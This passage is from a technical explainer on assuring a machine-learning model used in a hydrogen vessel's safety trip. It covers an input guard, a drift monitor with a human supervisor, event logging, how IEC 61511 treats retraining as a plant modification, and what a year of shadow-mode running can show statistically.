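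The study places the model at usage level D of ISO/IEC TR 5469, where AI cannot affect the safety function. This is debatable, because the model is meant to reduce demands on the emergency shutdown, and TR 5469 gives a change in demand rate as an example of level C. The study also didn't test whether the display helps operators. Concentrations in the channel levelled off after about 50 to 100 seconds, and the leak estimate takes the first ten seconds, so a crew might have little more time than on the vessel.

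### An input guard, a monitor and a human supervisor

The hydrogen system's safeguards come from a 2024 design by Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, which extends the architectures in TR 5469. An input guard first checks the incoming data against rules written by an expert. On the vessel, it could reject a missing flow reading, a value in the wrong format or a pressure signal that has not changed at all for an hour.

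A separate monitor then watches the model's inputs, internal workings and outputs. According to Myklebust and colleagues, it should look for outliers and drift, measure performance and produce an index of how far the model has degraded. It reports to a supervisor, who decides whether to keep the model in use or return to conventional control. Under TR 5469, the supervisor can be software, but the NTNU researchers want a person in that role so that users will trust the system. The last addition is an updating component, which retrains the model offline and only when the supervisor starts it.

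The monitor's hardest task is to tell harmless changes from dangerous ones. Flehmig and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answers don't, as when colder weather slightly lowers the inlet flow. In a semantic shift, the right answer for the same inputs changes. For example, if the plant fits a larger outlet valve, a position of 30% open may no longer restrict the flow. A monitor that flags every covariate shift will raise many false alarms, but one that ignores unfamiliar data may miss a semantic shift. To help the operator tell the two apart, the group proposes a view of the agent's internal workings.

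This division of work suits slow decisions better than fast ones. On the vessel, the handover to fixed logic has to be automatic, because a blockage leaves no time for someone to study the monitor's display. A person can then decide over hours or days whether the model should go back into service. The design also needs more evidence, because the hydrogen study leaves both the input guard and the monitor for future work.

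### What to log

Clause 16.2.9 requires plants to monitor the rate and causes of demands, what happened after each demand, equipment failures, and the causes and frequency of spurious trips. Lundteigen and Kvam add that plants can discover dangerous failures during demands and normal operation as well as in proof tests, and must follow up on failures found in any of these ways.

These records test the assumptions in the LOPA. Suppose the vessel's outlet blocks twice in the first five years, when the assumed rate was once in ten. There is a 9% chance of at least two blockages in that time even if the assumption is right, so the record doesn't disprove it. But if the true rate is 0.4 a year, the expected frequency of leaks is

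0.4 × 0.1 × 0.0049 = 0.0002 a year

or four times the tolerable figure. The plant should look for a common cause without waiting for a third blockage.

A learned model needs a more detailed log. For each event, the plant should save the model's inputs from the several minutes before it, the model's output, how long the model took to produce it, and the version in use. The plant should also record near misses, such as a blockage that the operator cleared at 45 bar, because they are real tests of a model that watches the pressure from the start. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) also recommends tracking data drift, the system's health and changes in its surroundings.

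The most informative entries are disagreements between the model and the conventional trip, but each combination has more than one explanation:

| Model | 47-bar trip | Possible explanations | Evidence to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals a demand | Acts | Real blockage, or a false high reading that misled both | A second pressure gauge and the flow records |
| Signals a demand | Doesn't act | False signal, or a blockage that the operator cleared | Operator's log and outlet valve position |
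| No signal | Acts | Demand that the model missed, or a transmitter reading high | Transmitter test and flow records |
| No signal | Doesn't act | Normal running, or a demand that both missed | Relief valve and flare records |

Once the model can close the valve, some of this evidence disappears. If the model shuts the inlet at 43 bar, nobody can tell from the pressure record whether the pressure would have reached 47. The plant then has to inspect the outlet after every trip to find out whether the demand was real, and should do so before the restart because restarting may clear a blockage.

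### Retraining as a plant modification

Retraining a model can change its output for any input, even though it may look like routine maintenance. IEC 61511 treats changes to a safety system's application program as modifications, and a plant should treat new model parameters the same way. Clause 17.2.3 requires an analysis of the effect on safety before the change is made. If the change could affect safety, the work returns to the earliest lifecycle phase that the change affects. Lundteigen describes the purpose of this review as finding any reason not to make the change.

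For the vessel, the starting points might be:

| Change | Where the work restarts |
|---|---|
| The plant begins to receive wetter gas | Hazard study, because the outlet may block in new ways |
| A new transmitter has a different range | Specification of the model's valid inputs |
| Engineers raise the model's trip threshold | Specification, because fewer false trips mean more missed demands |
| Developers retrain the model on another year of data | Training and testing |
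| The computer gets a new software library but keeps the same parameters | Integration tests of outputs and response time |

Before modifying the safety system, the plant must plan the re-verification, complete a functional safety assessment and authorise the change. Developers can presumably train a candidate model on an office computer before then, since that changes nothing on the plant, but they can't load it into the safety system until these steps are complete. The rules for road vehicles are similar. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 requires any modified AI system to be approved again before it returns to operation.

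Clause 16.3.1.6 requires full validation and a proof test of every safety function that a program change affects, but it allows partial testing after a suitable review. An engineer who changes one limit in conventional logic can often show that the other functions are unaffected, but retraining may alter every parameter in a neural network. Developers will therefore find it hard to justify testing only the cases they meant to improve.

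Each new version also needs to be tested on data that did not influence its development. Suppose the model misses three of 1,000 simulated blockages, the developers add similar cases to the training data, and the next version passes all 1,000. The perfect score doesn't support a claim about the new version's miss rate, because the developers used the test to improve the model. An independent tester should keep a separate test set that the developers never see, and replace it once its results have guided a change.

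Version control has to cover everything that can change the output, including the parameters, training data, input processing, trip threshold and software libraries. The IEC requires a record of the reason for each change, its approvals and tests, and the configuration history. The plant should keep the previous version ready to reinstall, but reinstalling it may not be safe if the gas or the instruments have changed since it was last in use.

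This process could take months, and plant staff may find a serious flaw in the meantime. They should then switch the model off and rely on the conventional trip rather than rush a new version into service. They can do this only if the conventional trip still meets the target by itself, which is another reason not to relax it after installing a model.

### What a year of silent running can show

Before giving the model any authority, the plant can run it in shadow mode, where it receives live data and records its decisions but isn't connected to the valve. Researchers on the EAST fusion machine began this way. Operators shouldn't see the output during the trial, because they might act on it and change the events being measured. The plant should also freeze the model and decide beforehand what counts as a false signal.

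Suppose the vessel's model runs silently for a year and gives no false signals. If such signals occur independently at an average rate of m a year, the chance of a year without any is e^(−m), which falls to 5% when m is 3.0. The plant can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below three a year. The next table gives the limits at 95% confidence for other results.

| False signals in the year | The true rate is below | The true rate is above |
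|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 a year | No lower limit |
| 1 | 4.7 a year | 0.05 a year |
| 2 | 6.3 a year | 0.36 a year |
| 5 | 10.5 a year | 2.0 a year |

A year is long enough to reject a bad model, since five false signals in that time would imply needless shutdowns costing at least $2 million a year, enough to end most proposals. Confirming a very good model takes much longer. Showing that its false-signal rate is below the 0.53 a year assumed earlier would take 5.7 years without a false signal on one vessel, or about seven months on ten similar vessels. Showing that it matches the pressure transmitter, which reads falsely high 0.0088 times a year, would take 340 vessel-years.

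The plant should count each run of false signals as one false trip. Even then, the trial may underestimate how often the model would cause false trips. A model with no authority never causes a restart, so the trial leaves out the unusual conditions that follow a false trip, when another false trip is more likely.

The year's trial will show very little about missed trips, because the outlet probably won't block during it. If one blockage does occur and the model recognises it, that establishes with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 95%. A trial on 100 similar vessels should produce about ten blockages. Recognising all ten would lower the limit to 26%, still far above the 0.5% target for the whole loop.

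The trial also shows how often inputs go missing, how long the model takes to respond and how many alerts the monitor raises, so the plant can replace the guesses in its fallback plan with measurements. Engineers can also use the recordings to test later versions of the model in a few hours, provided developers haven't trained those versions on the same data.

A learned model in the vessel's logic solver can't make up for the lack of demands with a longer record in service, even one without trouble. IEC 61511 lets plants select some devices on the basis of prior use, but for programmable logic solvers selected this way for SIL 2, clause 11.5.5.6 requires, among other conditions, that the system "does not use artificial intelligence or dynamic reconfiguration".
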